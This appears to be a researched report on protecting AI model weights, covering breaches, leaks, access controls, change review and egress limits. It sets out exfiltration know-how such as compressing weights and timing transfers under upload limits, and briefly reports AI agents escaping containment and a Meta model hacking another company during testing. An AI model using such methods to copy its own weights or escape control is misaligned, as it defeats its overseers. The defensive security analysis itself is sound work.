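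The researchers used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to write the attack on the forum server, after the earlier Opus 4.8 had failed. They had a version with some restrictions relaxed for authorised security work, and they carried out the remaining steps by hand. InfoCity reports that the work took under $3,000 in model use and a few hours of labour, spread over less than three days. Hacktron concludes that complicated code no longer protects ordinary companies, because a model can now turn a bug into a reliable attack. Hacktron is a security start-up with an interest in that conclusion, but the price is low enough that a developer should expect many more people to try such attacks.

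### Cathedral's access to Anthropic's Slack

In early October 2026 Cathedral Systems, another security start-up, told Anthropic that it had got into the company's internal data and messages. Most public details come from a draft of Cathedral's report that The Washington Post reviewed. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* describes how Cathedral's AI agents got in through flaws in third-party business software. The agents reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages. Some of those messages discussed Anthropic's advanced models, according to the business news site Inc. Russia.

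Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of its sales, human resources and IT systems. It said these systems held contact details for some customers and partners, along with basic user account records. According to Anthropic, Cathedral did not reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Anthropic's models. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws. Inc. Russia adds that Anthropic switched off the affected services until their suppliers confirmed the repairs.

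Cathedral's draft presents the episode as a warning that weaknesses in everyday office software can compromise even the most advanced organisations. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security and had broken the bounty programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to an absolute minimum, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

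Both companies have a financial stake in the matter. Cathedral sells cyber tools to the American government and recently won contracts with three federal agencies, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings at the Post's invitation. He considered the problem serious and thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, but he called the risk from connected applications a hard problem for the whole industry.

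Anthropic says that Cathedral spent several days attacking the company's own software without success before turning to the suppliers' tools. If so, the headline figure of 12 hours measures only the easiest way in, which is all an attacker needs, but the earlier failure is mildly good news about the systems Anthropic builds itself.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told TechRadar that a company's security "is capped by the weakest vendor you integrate with". This seems right for salaries and chat messages, but the risk to weights depends on whether the vendor's tool, or anything it can reach, has a path to weight storage. A sales application doesn't need one. Anthropic's account, if complete, describes a case in which weight storage stayed out of reach. The IT systems are more worrying, because in many companies the IT department resets passwords and registers new devices. An intruder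 who could do either might create a valid login for someone with access to the weights. The public accounts do not specify which IT systems Cathedral entered.

An anonymous senior official in the Trump administration told reporters that if such a young company could do this, China probably could too. That inference is reasonable for Anthropic's chat and personnel files, but much weaker for the weights, which neither side says Cathedral accessed.

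### What an intruder gets from chat

In 2023 an outsider broke into OpenAI's Slack and took details about its GPT-4 model. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only channels open to the whole company, according to The Indian Express. No public account suggests that the hacker reached model weights. Later that year Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, sent some board members a memo warning that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology.

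OpenAI's reply was meant to reassure, but anyone who steals one employee's login can read a channel that is open to all employees. Staff don't send weights over chat, because the files run to terabytes. But an intruder can learn there how a model works, where the team keeps its checkpoints and who approves access, and can sometimes find a key that someone pasted in a hurry.

Chat also matters because so much work goes through it. Slack's *Scaling Smarter*, a marketing page about Anthropic, describes how sales, engineering and research staff all use the service, and how Claude summarises important conversations from dozens of channels in a daily briefing. An intruder who obtained the briefing could find those conversations without reading every channel. A developer can keep discussion of checkpoints and access in restricted channels, exclude those channels from automatic summaries, and delete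 old messages.

### How the number of accounts changes the odds

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose that every account with access to the weights has a 0.1 per cent chance of falling to an attacker in a given year, independently of the others. One account then has a 0.999 chance of surviving the year. The chance that all *n* accounts survive is 0.999 to the power *n*, so the chance that at least one falls is

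1 − 0.999ⁿ

For 1,000 accounts this comes to 63 per cent, and for 50 accounts to 4.9 per cent.

If one person has to request a copy of the weights and another has to approve it, the attacker needs two accounts. The attack then fails if no account is compromised or only one is. The chance that exactly one is compromised is *n* × 0.001 × 0.999ⁿ⁻¹. Subtracting this from the earlier chance of at least one leaves a risk of 26 per cent for 1,000 accounts and 0.12 per cent for 50. Cutting the list from 1,000 people to 50 therefore reduces the risk about thirteenfold when the attacker needs one account, and more than two-hundredfold when the attacker needs two.

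These figures depend heavily on accounts being compromised independently, which tends not to be the case in real offices. If the 50 people share 25 laptops in pairs, a single infected laptop gives the attacker two accounts. If each laptop has a 0.1 per cent chance of infection, the chance that at least one is infected is about 2.5 per cent, some twenty times the 0.12 per cent that the developer thought it had achieved.

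A shared login system connects far more accounts than a laptop does. Hacktron's researchers got into several employees' accounts through one flaw. OpenAI reported that on 21 July 2026, a problem with a database behind its identity services stopped some users from logging in to ChatGPT, Codex and its platform for outside developers. The outage did not involve a break-in, but it shows that many separate products can depend on one component.

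The last column of the table adds a 1 per cent annual chance, also invented, that a flaw in the shared login system opens every account at once.

| Accounts with access | Attacker needs one account | Attacker needs two accounts | Attacker needs two, with a possible shared login flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% | 27% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.12% | 1.1% |

The shared flaw adds little to the risk for the careless developer with 1,000 accounts, which was already high, but it raises the careful developer's risk about ninefold and makes up most of the risk that remains. Once a developer has shortened the list and added a second approver, it should work on the login system next, since removing another five people from the list would reduce the risk very little.

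### Hardware keys and short sessions

A hardware key is a small device that holds a secret and never releases it. When someone logs in, the website sends a fresh challenge and the device returns an answer that works only for that website. Someone might type a password into a fake login page, but the page can't get a usable answer from the device. Passkeys work the same way and can also be stored on a phone or laptop.

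In April 2026, OpenAI announced an optional security mode for ChatGPT accounts that also covers Codex. The mode requires passkeys or hardware keys, shortens sessions and tightens account recovery, according to Signal and Syntax's *OpenAI introduces Advanced Account Security for passkeys and recovery keys* (2026). From 1 September, OpenAI required members of its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to use hardware-backed passkeys or lose access to its advanced models, according to ThreatCluster's *OpenAI Mandates Hardware-Backed Passkeys for Cybersecurity Access*. Both measures apply to customers and outside members, so they don't show what OpenAI requires of the staff who handle weights.

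A hardware key protects little beyond the login itself. Tom's Hardware describes Hacktron's researchers using stolen session tokens to get past the usual login screens. Requiring a hardware key at those screens would not have helped unless the service had asked for it again. An attacker can also get around the key through account recovery if the help desk resets the login of anyone who convincingly claims to have lost their device. Service accounts can't use a hardware key because no person is there to touch it, so they need short-lived tokens tied to a particular machine.

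Short sessions limit how long a stolen token works. The July outage showed that a session can continue without the login system, because people who had already signed in to ChatGPT could keep using it. The developer therefore also needs a way to cancel open sessions, since closing the login page may not remove an intruder who already has one.

Shorter sessions also make two-person rules stronger. In the example with 50 accounts, the annual risk is 0.12 per cent if an attacker can steal one account in January and keep access to it until they steal the other in November. If every stolen credential stopped working within a week, the two thefts would have to happen within a week of each other. About 4 per cent of pairs of random dates in a year are that close, so the annual risk would fall to roughly one in 20,000. A patient attacker would not choose dates at random, so the true benefit would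 be smaller. Short sessions also don't help much if the attacker controls the employee's laptop, because a new session starts whenever the employee logs in again. Even an eight-hour session is long enough to move two terabytes on a fast connection.

### Least privilege and multi-party approval

Least privilege limits what a stolen credential can open. Researchers at BeyondTrust, a security company, found a flaw in Codex that allowed the theft of tokens for users' accounts on GitHub, a service that stores code. They told OpenAI in December 2025. OpenAI issued an urgent fix a week later and had also reduced the tokens' access by the end of January 2026, according to hasamba, a pseudonymous poster who summarized the report. The reduced access also limits the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet. The summary does not mention model weights.

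Least privilege is most valuable when it lets people use a model without letting them copy it. PointGuard AI's *A Contractor’s Keys Unlocked Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Preview* reports that outsiders used the login of someone at a contractor to reach Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. They were able to use the model, and Anthropic said it had seen no evidence of activity beyond the contractor's environment. If the login had also allowed the contractor to download the model's files, the outsiders could have stolen the model.

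Some people need broad access, such as those who administer the storage system and repair it at night, and least privilege can't protect against the theft of their credentials. Multi-party approval is meant to reduce this risk by requiring at least two authorised people to consent to a sensitive action. In a sound version, an engineer asks to copy a named checkpoint to a named destination. The system holds the request and shows those exact details to an approver, who signs with a hardware key on a different machine. The system then permits that one copy, for a short time, and records both names. If the approval covered "storage maintenance" in general, an intruder could wait for a legitimate request and copy something else under it.

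The two-person rule fails if one administrator can create new accounts or change the list of approvers. An attacker with that administrator's login can create an account for a fake colleague and use it to approve their own request. Adding an approver, raising an egress limit and switching off logs should therefore need two people as well. A developer can't leave its service down all night while it looks for a second approver, so it can keep an emergency login that one person can use alone, provided that any use immediately alerts several people and is reviewed the next day.

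An approver who receives forty requests a day and has never seen a bad one will start to approve them without reading them. The developer can require approval only for the few actions that copy weights or change who can copy them, and can occasionally send a fake request to test whether approvers refuse it.

Even a perfect approval rule covers only the actions that go through it, and the servers that answer users read the weights too often for anyone to approve each read. An intruder who takes over one of those servers, or its service account, may never need to request approval. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights eighth among the most important areas for work. If such a module could run the model without releasing the weights, an intruder with a stolen administrator's login could misuse the model but not copy it.

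## How do wrong settings and unreviewed changes expose the weights?

System settings control whether one person can copy a checkpoint alone, which networks can reach the weights, and whether logs record who opened them. A developer can therefore lose one of these safeguards without anyone stealing a credential, if an administrator sets it up wrongly or a colleague later changes a correct setting.

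Wrong settings and unreviewed changes need different remedies. Configuration management means keeping systems at known, intended settings and recording those settings. Change control means that someone authorises, reviews and tests a change before it takes effect. Suppose the recorded settings let every employee read the checkpoint store, because whoever built it never considered who needed access. A program that compares the live settings with the record every night will find no difference, and there will be no change to review. Only a person who asks who needs access will find the fault. Now suppose the record allows twelve people, and an engineer opens the store to everyone on a Friday to fix a failing job. Change control would have prevented this, and the nightly comparison would catch it by Saturday.

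| Area | Wrong from the start | Right at first, then changed without review |
|---|---|---|
| Storage permissions | A new storage area lets every staff account read checkpoints | An engineer opens a restricted area to fix a job and forgets to close it |
| Network separation | Test servers share a network with office laptops | A team opens a temporary route for a supplier and leaves it open |
| Logging | The system records logins but not which files people read | Somebody turns off detailed logs because they are filling a disk |
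| Checkpoint inventory | Nobody adds a new data centre to the list of places to search | A team turns off automatic registration because it slows down saving |

Faults in logging are the hardest to notice, because a log that has stopped recording looks much like one from a week with little activity. A developer can set an alarm for missing entries, such as when a busy checkpoint store has no recorded reads. Developers also choose how long to keep logs. Google could trace Linwei Ding's uploads back more than 19 months because it still had the network history. If it had deleted entries after a year, it would have lost the first seven months.

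### Anthropic's two exposures in March 2026

Two accidental exposures at Anthropic came to light within a week of each other, and they illustrate the two kinds of fault fairly well.

On 26 March, Fortune magazine told Anthropic that close to 3,000 unpublished files linked to the company's blog were open to the public. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) attributes the exposure to the outside software Anthropic used to publish the blog, which made every uploaded file public unless the user changed a setting. Many of the files were discarded images and logos, but they also included a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had not yet released, and details of a private retreat for European chief executives. Anthropic cut off public access that day.

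Anthropic blamed human error in configuring the software. That is probably true, but people who have to remember a setting for every file will sometimes forget it. If uploads had been private by default, forgetting the setting would only have delayed the publication of an image. Nolan does not mention weights among the files, but does not explicitly rule them out either. Blog software has no use for weights, so putting them there would have been a separate and much stranger mistake.

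Five days later, the security researcher Chaofan Shou found the full source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in a public software registry. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) explains that version 2.1.88 included a source map, a file that links the compact code a computer runs to the original code programmers wrote. Within hours, people had copied the code to several public repositories. Nolan's *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (2026) reports that the code ran to around 500,000 lines, and that the leak exposed the software that instructs the model how to use other tools, but not the weights.

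Roy Paz of LayerX Security, who reviewed the leak for Fortune, thought someone had taken a shortcut past the normal release safeguards. Anthropic denied this. If Anthropic is right, the release passed every normal check because none of them covered this file. That would be a worse fault than a shortcut, because an employee who followed all the rules could repeat it. Nolan notes that an early version of Claude Code exposed its original code in a similar way in February 2025, so the company had 13 months to add a check. Before each release, a simple program could compare the package's contents with a list of the files that belong in it and block anything extra.

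A second setting may have been wrong. TechRadar's *Anthropic confirms it leaked 512,000 lines of Claude Code source code* relays a claim by whoever posted the code on GitHub that the source map pointed to an archive in Anthropic's cloud storage. If so, the storage must have let strangers read the archive. This matters more for weights than the rest of the episode does, because a two-terabyte file would be noticed in a small software package, but a link to it takes up only a few dozen characters. Strict permissions on the storage would have made the link useless.

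### OpenAI's shared repository and test tools

OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, or monorepo, according to five unnamed people in a November 2026 Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. This is why staff complained that anyone who could read the code could see so many projects, including sensitive ones outside their own work. Companies like monorepos because engineers can find everything in one place and update shared code everywhere at once. The wide access seems to have been intended. If so, the setting was wrong from the start, and a nightly comparison would never have flagged it.

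The repository was so dense and complicated that it may have deterred some attackers, but AI agents can now sift through that much material. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, says in *The Defender's Window* that AI models make old security gaps in general easier to find, including "forgotten permissions". A developer that has relied on clutter to hide its mistakes should expect outsiders to find them.

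OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo contains neither all of its code nor critical details of its models, such as the weights. It also said it had restricted access to sensitive work, which one of the five people confirmed. Nothing in the public record contradicts this. But a repository can affect the security of weights stored elsewhere. Many companies store their system settings as text files alongside their code, and a program applies whatever the files contain. At such a company, anyone who can get a change accepted in the file that controls access to the weights can change who may read them. Reuters does not report whether OpenAI works this way.

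Three of the people also told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes in which researchers stress-test new models. Employees often modified these tools for their work, and the changes were not always tested for security problems. OpenAI said that it now regularly reviews its internal tools, though the report does not give a start date.

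No one has claimed that an outsider reached weights through one of these tools. The risk is plausible because a sandbox has to run the model or connect to a server that does. In 2026, several AI agents also escaped environments meant to contain them. Regular reviews help but leave long gaps. If reviewers check a tool every quarter and a researcher weakens it on a random day, the weakness lasts six or seven weeks on average until the next review. Reviewing each change to the sandbox's barriers before it takes effect would close that gap.

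### Keeping count of the checkpoints

A developer can apply the right settings only to the copies of the weights it knows about. A training run that lasts 90 days and saves a checkpoint every hour creates 2,160 copies, which would fill more than four petabytes at two terabytes each. Storage programs therefore delete most checkpoints on a schedule. This schedule is also a setting, and an engineer who suspends it to investigate a fault may leave hundreds of near-finished models on disk.

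A useful inventory entry records where a copy is, which checkpoint it came from, who is responsible for it and when it should be deleted. It is easiest to create the entry when a program writes the file, because nobody has to remember to do it. People also copy files by hand, so searches for unrecorded copies are still necessary. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), the co-leader of a task force on RAND's highest security level, said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops. She expected the practice to shrink, but named no company and gave no figures. RAND's SL2, the second of its five security levels, already requires developers to keep weights on servers, so a developer with copies on laptops does not meet even that level.

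Compressed copies are easy to miss. Developers often shrink a model by storing each weight with fewer digits, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers commonly serve models at a half or even a quarter of their full size. A search for files as large as the original will miss these copies, and so will a search for the original's digital fingerprint, because compression changes every part of the file. Storage programs also split large checkpoints into pieces, so a 2.1-terabyte model may be stored as 1,000 files of 2.1 gigabytes, each no bigger than a film. The inventory has to record which model each copy was made from, so that the original's restrictions automatically apply to compressed versions.

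Brown and colleagues also tested a way to tell copies apart after a theft. They hid a short code in the weights to record when and where a copy was made, and could still read all of it after further training. They did not test whether someone could deliberately remove it. A developer could use such a code to identify which of its stores had leaked, but only if the stolen copy was found.

### How long the weights take to leave

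*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Ryan Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research, argues for egress limits because weights are far larger than most things people want to protect, such as source code or a dissident's emails.

A model with 1.05 trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2.1 terabytes. A connection of 10 gigabits per second, or 1.25 gigabytes per second, can send the whole file out in 28 minutes. If transfers are limited to one megabyte per second, it takes about 24 days. Compression shortens both times in proportion to the reduction in file size.

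| Size of the copy | At 10 gigabits per second | At 1 megabyte per second |
|---|---|---|
| Full size, 2.1 TB | 28 minutes | 24 days |
| Half, 1.05 TB | 14 minutes | 12 days |
| A quarter, 525 GB | 7 minutes | 6 days |
| A sixteenth, 131 GB | Under 2 minutes | 36 hours |
| A hundredth, 21 GB | 17 seconds | 6 hours |

The first three rows describe files that developers routinely have on their servers. The last two are based on a claim by Brown and colleagues that a thief who doesn't need to run the model immediately could shrink it 16 to 100 times with little loss. Their evidence comes from small, openly published models. At roughly tenfold compression, one with 7 billion parameters fell from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent on a multiple-choice test where guessing would score about 25. They found signs that larger models compress better, but did not run full tests on them. A developer would be sensible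 to plan around the quarter-size copy, which certainly exists, and to keep a wide margin in case the smaller ones are possible.

A limit also has to cover every way out of the network. If a hundred servers may each send one megabyte per second, together they can send a hundred, and the full file can leave in under six hours. A single exception can do more damage. If the developer limits every connection to one megabyte per second except a 10-gigabit-per-second link for nightly backups, the weights can leave through that link in 28 minutes.

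Such exceptions are common because the limit interferes with real work. In a May 2025 report on ASL-3, a company standard meant to protect weights against most attackers, Anthropic described its egress controls as preliminary. It expected to lower the limits over time until a thief could hardly remove the weights before someone noticed. It also listed reducing exceptions and bypasses as part of the remaining work on its security controls generally. According to the report, setting a limit also required the company to find out how data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect problems.

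### Why somebody has to read the alerts

An egress limit usually only delays a theft, but the delay helps if staff notice the transfer before it ends. The longer the transfer takes, the more likely they are to notice it. If staff have a 10 per cent chance of noticing on any given day, they have a 92 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²⁴) of catching the full 24-day transfer and a 47 per cent chance of catching a quarter-size copy, which takes six days. Brown and colleagues assume a careful attacker who keeps the daily chance down to 0.1 per cent, a figure they call highly situational. Staff would then catch the full transfer 2.4 per cent of the time and the quarter-size copy 0.6 per cent of the time. With the same egress limit, the difference comes from whether anyone looks at the unusual traffic and has the authority to cut it off.

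A much lower limit on outgoing data could protect the weights even if nobody noticed an attempt to steal them. At 10 kilobytes per second, copying out the full file would take more than six and a half years, by which time the model would be obsolete. *Prevent Exfiltration*, an unofficial web copy of guidance for SL5, calls for limits low enough to make even undetected theft impractical, and built into the hardware so that an intruder who controls the software can't raise them.

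*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* points out that a developer can't set the limit on data leaving its servers below the amount it has to send to customers. In the post's example, the limit is 100 gigabytes a day, and stealing the 2.1-terabyte file would take 21 days. The accompanying paper, *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026), reports that existing methods that use a language model to compress text can reduce it to about a tenth of its size without losing any information. If customers' text used up the entire 100 gigabytes, the developer could then lower the limit to 10 gigabytes a day, and the theft would take 210 days. Asking the model for a shorter answer before compressing it reduces the text to about 3 per cent of its original size, which would extend the theft to nearly two years.

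These savings require extra computation, and a shorter answer isn't always the one a customer wanted. Quality can fall far under the most extreme method that Rinberg and colleagues tested. A small model on the receiving side asks the large model ten yes-or-no questions and uses the replies to improve its own answer, so only ten bits cross the barrier. On harder tests, this allowed the small model to solve between 7 and 38 per cent of the problems that it had failed and the large model could solve. Much of the improvement also appeared when the small model answered its own questions, so the large model contributed less than those figures suggest. Few paying customers would accept such a service, though it might be good enough for some internal uses.

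A strict limit on outgoing data is much harder to set when a model's users also receive images, audio and video. Brown and colleagues estimate that a user who receives ten pages of text a day needs about 30 kilobytes, while one who also receives an image, half an hour of speech and half an hour of video needs more than a gigabyte. They suggest that developers generate the images, speech and video on separate machines, so that the servers holding the language model's weights only need to send out text. A strict limit is easier to set on training clusters, because they serve no customers and their results are mostly small.

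### A change process for systems that touch the weights

Most of the failures above would have been harder to make under an ordinary change process. In one invented case, an infrastructure team wants to copy a 2.1-terabyte checkpoint to a new data centre. The copy would take 24 days under the one-megabyte-per-second limit, so the team asks for a temporary exception.

1. In its request, the team names the checkpoint, the destination and the connection, explains why the copy is necessary, and describes how it will undo the change.
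2. A reviewer from outside the team looks for a safer way to do the job. A private link between the two data centres, for example, would leave the limit on the public network untouched.
3. The team tests the change with a dummy file of the same size. It checks that the file reaches the new data centre, that other destinations remain blocked and that the alarm for large transfers still goes off.
4. The team opens one connection and sends a small part of the checkpoint while someone watches, before it sends the rest.
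5. If anything unexpected happens, a prepared program restores the old settings at once. Staff then check the logs for the whole period the connection was open, because restoring a setting doesn't bring back a copy that has already left.
6. The exception ends automatically, and a team that needs more time has to make a new request.

Even a short exception can let too much data out. A connection of 10 gigabits per second carries 4.5 terabytes in an hour, enough for two full copies of the model. The exception should therefore also end once 2.1 terabytes have gone to the approved destination. Urgent repairs can skip the queue if somebody reviews them the next day, as with an emergency login. Without that review, staff would soon learn that they could get changes done fastest by calling them urgent.

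Anthropic reported using several parts of such a process in May 2025. It required extra reviews for some changes to repositories containing weights or security infrastructure, a cryptographic signature on each change, and a named team responsible for the most critical files. It also reviewed the security of infrastructure changes and set configuration standards. This is the company's own account of its rules, and large developers rarely publish one. The Claude Code leak ten months later suggests that strict review in one part of a company may not carry over to others. It doesn't show that these rules failed, because they may never have applied to a tool for customers.

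### What this costs research

Researchers change their code every day, and many of the changes turn out to be useless. Reviewing all of them carefully would take a lot of staff time. Suppose 500 researchers each make two changes a day and a proper security review takes 20 minutes. The reviews would take 333 hours a day, the full-time work of about 42 people. If only 20 of the 1,000 changes affect the protection of the weights, one person could review those in less than seven hours.

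The code researchers change most often is training code, which can't run without using the weights. Reviewing every change that touches the weights would therefore send a large share of the daily work to the reviewers. It makes more sense to review changes to the settings instead. Researchers can change a training program as they like, as long as it runs inside an environment where separate code, which they can't edit, controls the storage permissions, network connections and logs. A careless change might then ruin an experiment, but it could not let the weights leave the environment. The environment should also make each experiment save its results as a new file, so that a mistake can't overwrite a good checkpoint.

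This arrangement takes months to build, and the people who could build it are often rushing to finish the next model. In a post quoted by The Indian Express, Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote of AI company leaders, "It is more important to them to move fast than to be secure." Thiergart, who wants much stronger security than developers have now, also accepts that the extreme separation of information typical of secret government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. Anthropic says, without giving measurements, that its own review rules did not significantly slow its engineers, partly because Claude helps review routine changes to less sensitive files.

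Postponing the work can also disrupt development. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the scaling of its models, and paused some of their training for two weeks, while it strengthened its safeguards. It explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its standards for monitoring, alignment and security had to stay ahead of the growing risks. The pause covered much more than change control, so it can't show how much disruption a review process would have prevented. But a developer can introduce reviews one system at a time while research continues, and it has far less choice about timing after an incident.

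## How do copies and access given to outsiders leak?

A change process protects the weights only on machines the developer controls. Once a customer or a university has a copy, its own administrators decide who may open the files, and the developer's egress limits and alarms no longer apply.

Developers have good reasons to share their models with outsiders. Academic researchers find faults that the developer missed, and early customers show whether a product works. Cloud companies own many of the chips that large models need. Outside evaluators can make safety claims more credible because they didn't build the model, and contractors write training examples and grade answers. Some of these outsiders need the weights themselves, but many need only an API, which lets a program send questions to a model and get answers back.

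| Arrangement | What the outsider usually gets | Who controls the machines | Who keeps the logs | Who can delete the copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research licence | Weight files | The researcher's institution | The institution, if anyone | The institution |
| Early customer with its own copy | Weight files | The customer | The customer | The customer |
| Early customer with API access | Answers | The developer or its cloud provider | The developer or its cloud provider | The customer has no copy |
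| Cloud hosting | Weight files, ideally encrypted | The cloud provider | The provider for the machines, the developer for its own accounts | The developer gives the order and the provider's systems carry it out |
| Outside evaluator | Answers, sometimes internal measurements or files | The developer for the model, the evaluator for its tests | Both | The evaluator, if it received files |
| Contractor | A login to some of the developer's tools | The developer for the model, the contractor for its staff's laptops | Both | The contractor, if it received files |

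When outsiders hold the files, the developer has to trust them to delete their copies. Linwei Ding signed a statement for Google that he had deleted everything, but it provided little assurance. Evaluators can also cause problems without holding any weights. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) reports that a misconfiguration by the testing company Irregular gave a Meta model internet access. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a single partner had built all four of the tests in which Anthropic's models got online.

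### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023 and offered the weights for non-commercial research to applicants it approved case by case. The model appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board, a week after the announcement, according to a short proposal for better security in AI research by Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish.

The approved researchers had lawful copies, so the files could leak without a break-in at Meta. One of them could have posted the files or passed them to someone who did. Some people speculated that the leak was intentional, to avoid accountability for an open release, but Volkov and colleagues offer no evidence for this.

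Meta asked websites to take copies down, but this slowed their spread only a little because people were also sending the files directly between their own computers. Refusing further applications would not have affected the copies already in circulation. In July 2023 Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. That release made the secrecy of the earlier weights matter less, though it doesn't show that the leak changed Meta's plans.

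The second leak came in January 2024, when a model from the French developer Mistral appeared on 4chan under the name Miqu. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. He described it as an old model that the company had "distributed quite openly". Mistral had given the customer a copy, so this leak needed no break-in either.

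Mistral had based the model on Llama 2 so that it could start working with a few customers quickly. The model had 70 billion weights, and the leaked version was quantised, or compressed. At half a byte per weight, a model of that size takes up 35 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary memory stick. Mistral's model beat every language model except GPT-4 in one test, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*.

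Mensch responded mildly in public. Volkov and colleagues show him suggesting, on the web page that hosted the leaked copy, that the poster might credit Mistral. In the discussion that followed, *Might consider attribution*, one user called the leak a publicity win for the company. Another called the model stolen and pointed out that an early-access version might have had serious faults that nobody had found yet. Mistral had less reason to worry because the model was old and the company published some of its models anyway. A developer with a more dangerous model could have dropped the customer or sued, but neither would have retrieved the files.

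In both cases, the weights themselves leaked despite the recipient's promise to keep them private. Giving the customer only API access would have prevented the Mistral leak, at least by this route, because the customer's employee would have had no file to post. Anthropic seems to have planned to release Claude Mythos this way. Draft announcements that leaked in March 2026 described API access for early customers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026).

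### Using Mythos without holding it

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reported on 21 April 2026 that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release. According to The Next Web, the group proved this to Bloomberg with screenshots and a live demonstration.

One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, adds that the group guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up that helps AI companies train models. If this is right, the Mercor break-in helped the group use a restricted Anthropic model.

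Anthropic was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment and had found no compromise of its own systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. This does not confirm that the access took place, although a live demonstration is good evidence that it did. Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation.

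The reports describe people using the model, but not taking its weights. A system for sending questions to a model does not need to expose the model's files. Whether the weights were reachable depends on what else the contractor's login gave access to, which is not public.

Because the group had access to the model but not its weights, Anthropic could cancel the login, review the group's questions and limit how many more it could ask. A thief with the weights could have asked the model anything, unobserved, for as long as they liked. Unauthorised use is still serious when a model is good at finding software flaws, even though this group reportedly did not use it for cyberattacks. Someone could also collect the model's answers to train an imitation.

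David Lindner, chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online forum had got into Anthropic's Mythos model, it had "already been breached by China". Anthropic had shared Mythos with about 40 companies, where he thought thousands of people probably had access. With that many users, it is plausible that a foreign intelligence agency has used the model. That wouldn't mean any agency has the weights, since none of those people needed a copy of them to use the model.

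Access to a model should not depend on keeping its location secret. The server can check on every request whether the account is allowed to use that model, and refuse a contractor who guesses the right address. Anthropic could also compare each contractor's use with the work it is paying for. The group was reportedly still using Mythos when Bloomberg published its story, so any monitoring had not led anyone to cut off the group's access.

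### Weights on rented machines

A developer that trains or runs a model in the cloud puts its weights on another company's computers. The provider controls the buildings, the hardware and the software that divides each machine among customers, while the developer usually controls its own accounts and storage permissions. Either company can therefore expose the weights. If the developer makes its storage public, for example, the provider's physical security does little to protect them.

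The developer has even less control when a cloud provider sells access to the model. On Amazon Bedrock, for example, Amazon runs other companies' models in accounts that those companies cannot access. This keeps customers' prompts private from the developer, but the developer must rely on Amazon to notice if someone copies the weights.

Encryption can solve much of the deletion problem. A developer that deletes a checkpoint can't inspect every backup or discarded disk in the provider's warehouses. If it encrypted the checkpoint with a key that only it holds, it can destroy the key and make any forgotten copy unreadable. This doesn't help with decrypted copies that someone made while the model was running.

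Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights while they are in use. The processor produces a signed report of the software running inside its sealed region. The developer's key server checks the report and releases the decryption key only if the software exactly matches the approved version. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked confidential computing fourth among the most important areas for work, ahead of the tamper-resistant weight module.

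The protection depends on the hardware, and in 2025 academic researchers defeated it on current Intel and AMD processors by attaching equipment worth less than $1,000 to a server's memory. They needed physical access to the machine, which an outside hacker lacks but a cloud provider's technicians have. A developer worried about those technicians would also want locked cabinets, cameras and two-person maintenance.

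Cloud hosting is a concern because of how much the provider controls. There are no known thefts of weights from a provider, so it is hard to say how likely one is.

### From an altered package to OpenAI's code

Software suppliers can also gain access that nobody meant to give them. Programmers build on packages, which are pieces of code that volunteers and companies publish for others to use. Installing a package usually runs a stranger's code on an employee's computer, with that employee's access.

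On 11 May 2026, attackers took six minutes to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a popular set of tools for building websites. They had exploited weak settings in TanStack's automated release system, so the malicious versions came from TanStack's genuine publishing identity, according to *CVE-2026-45321*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database.

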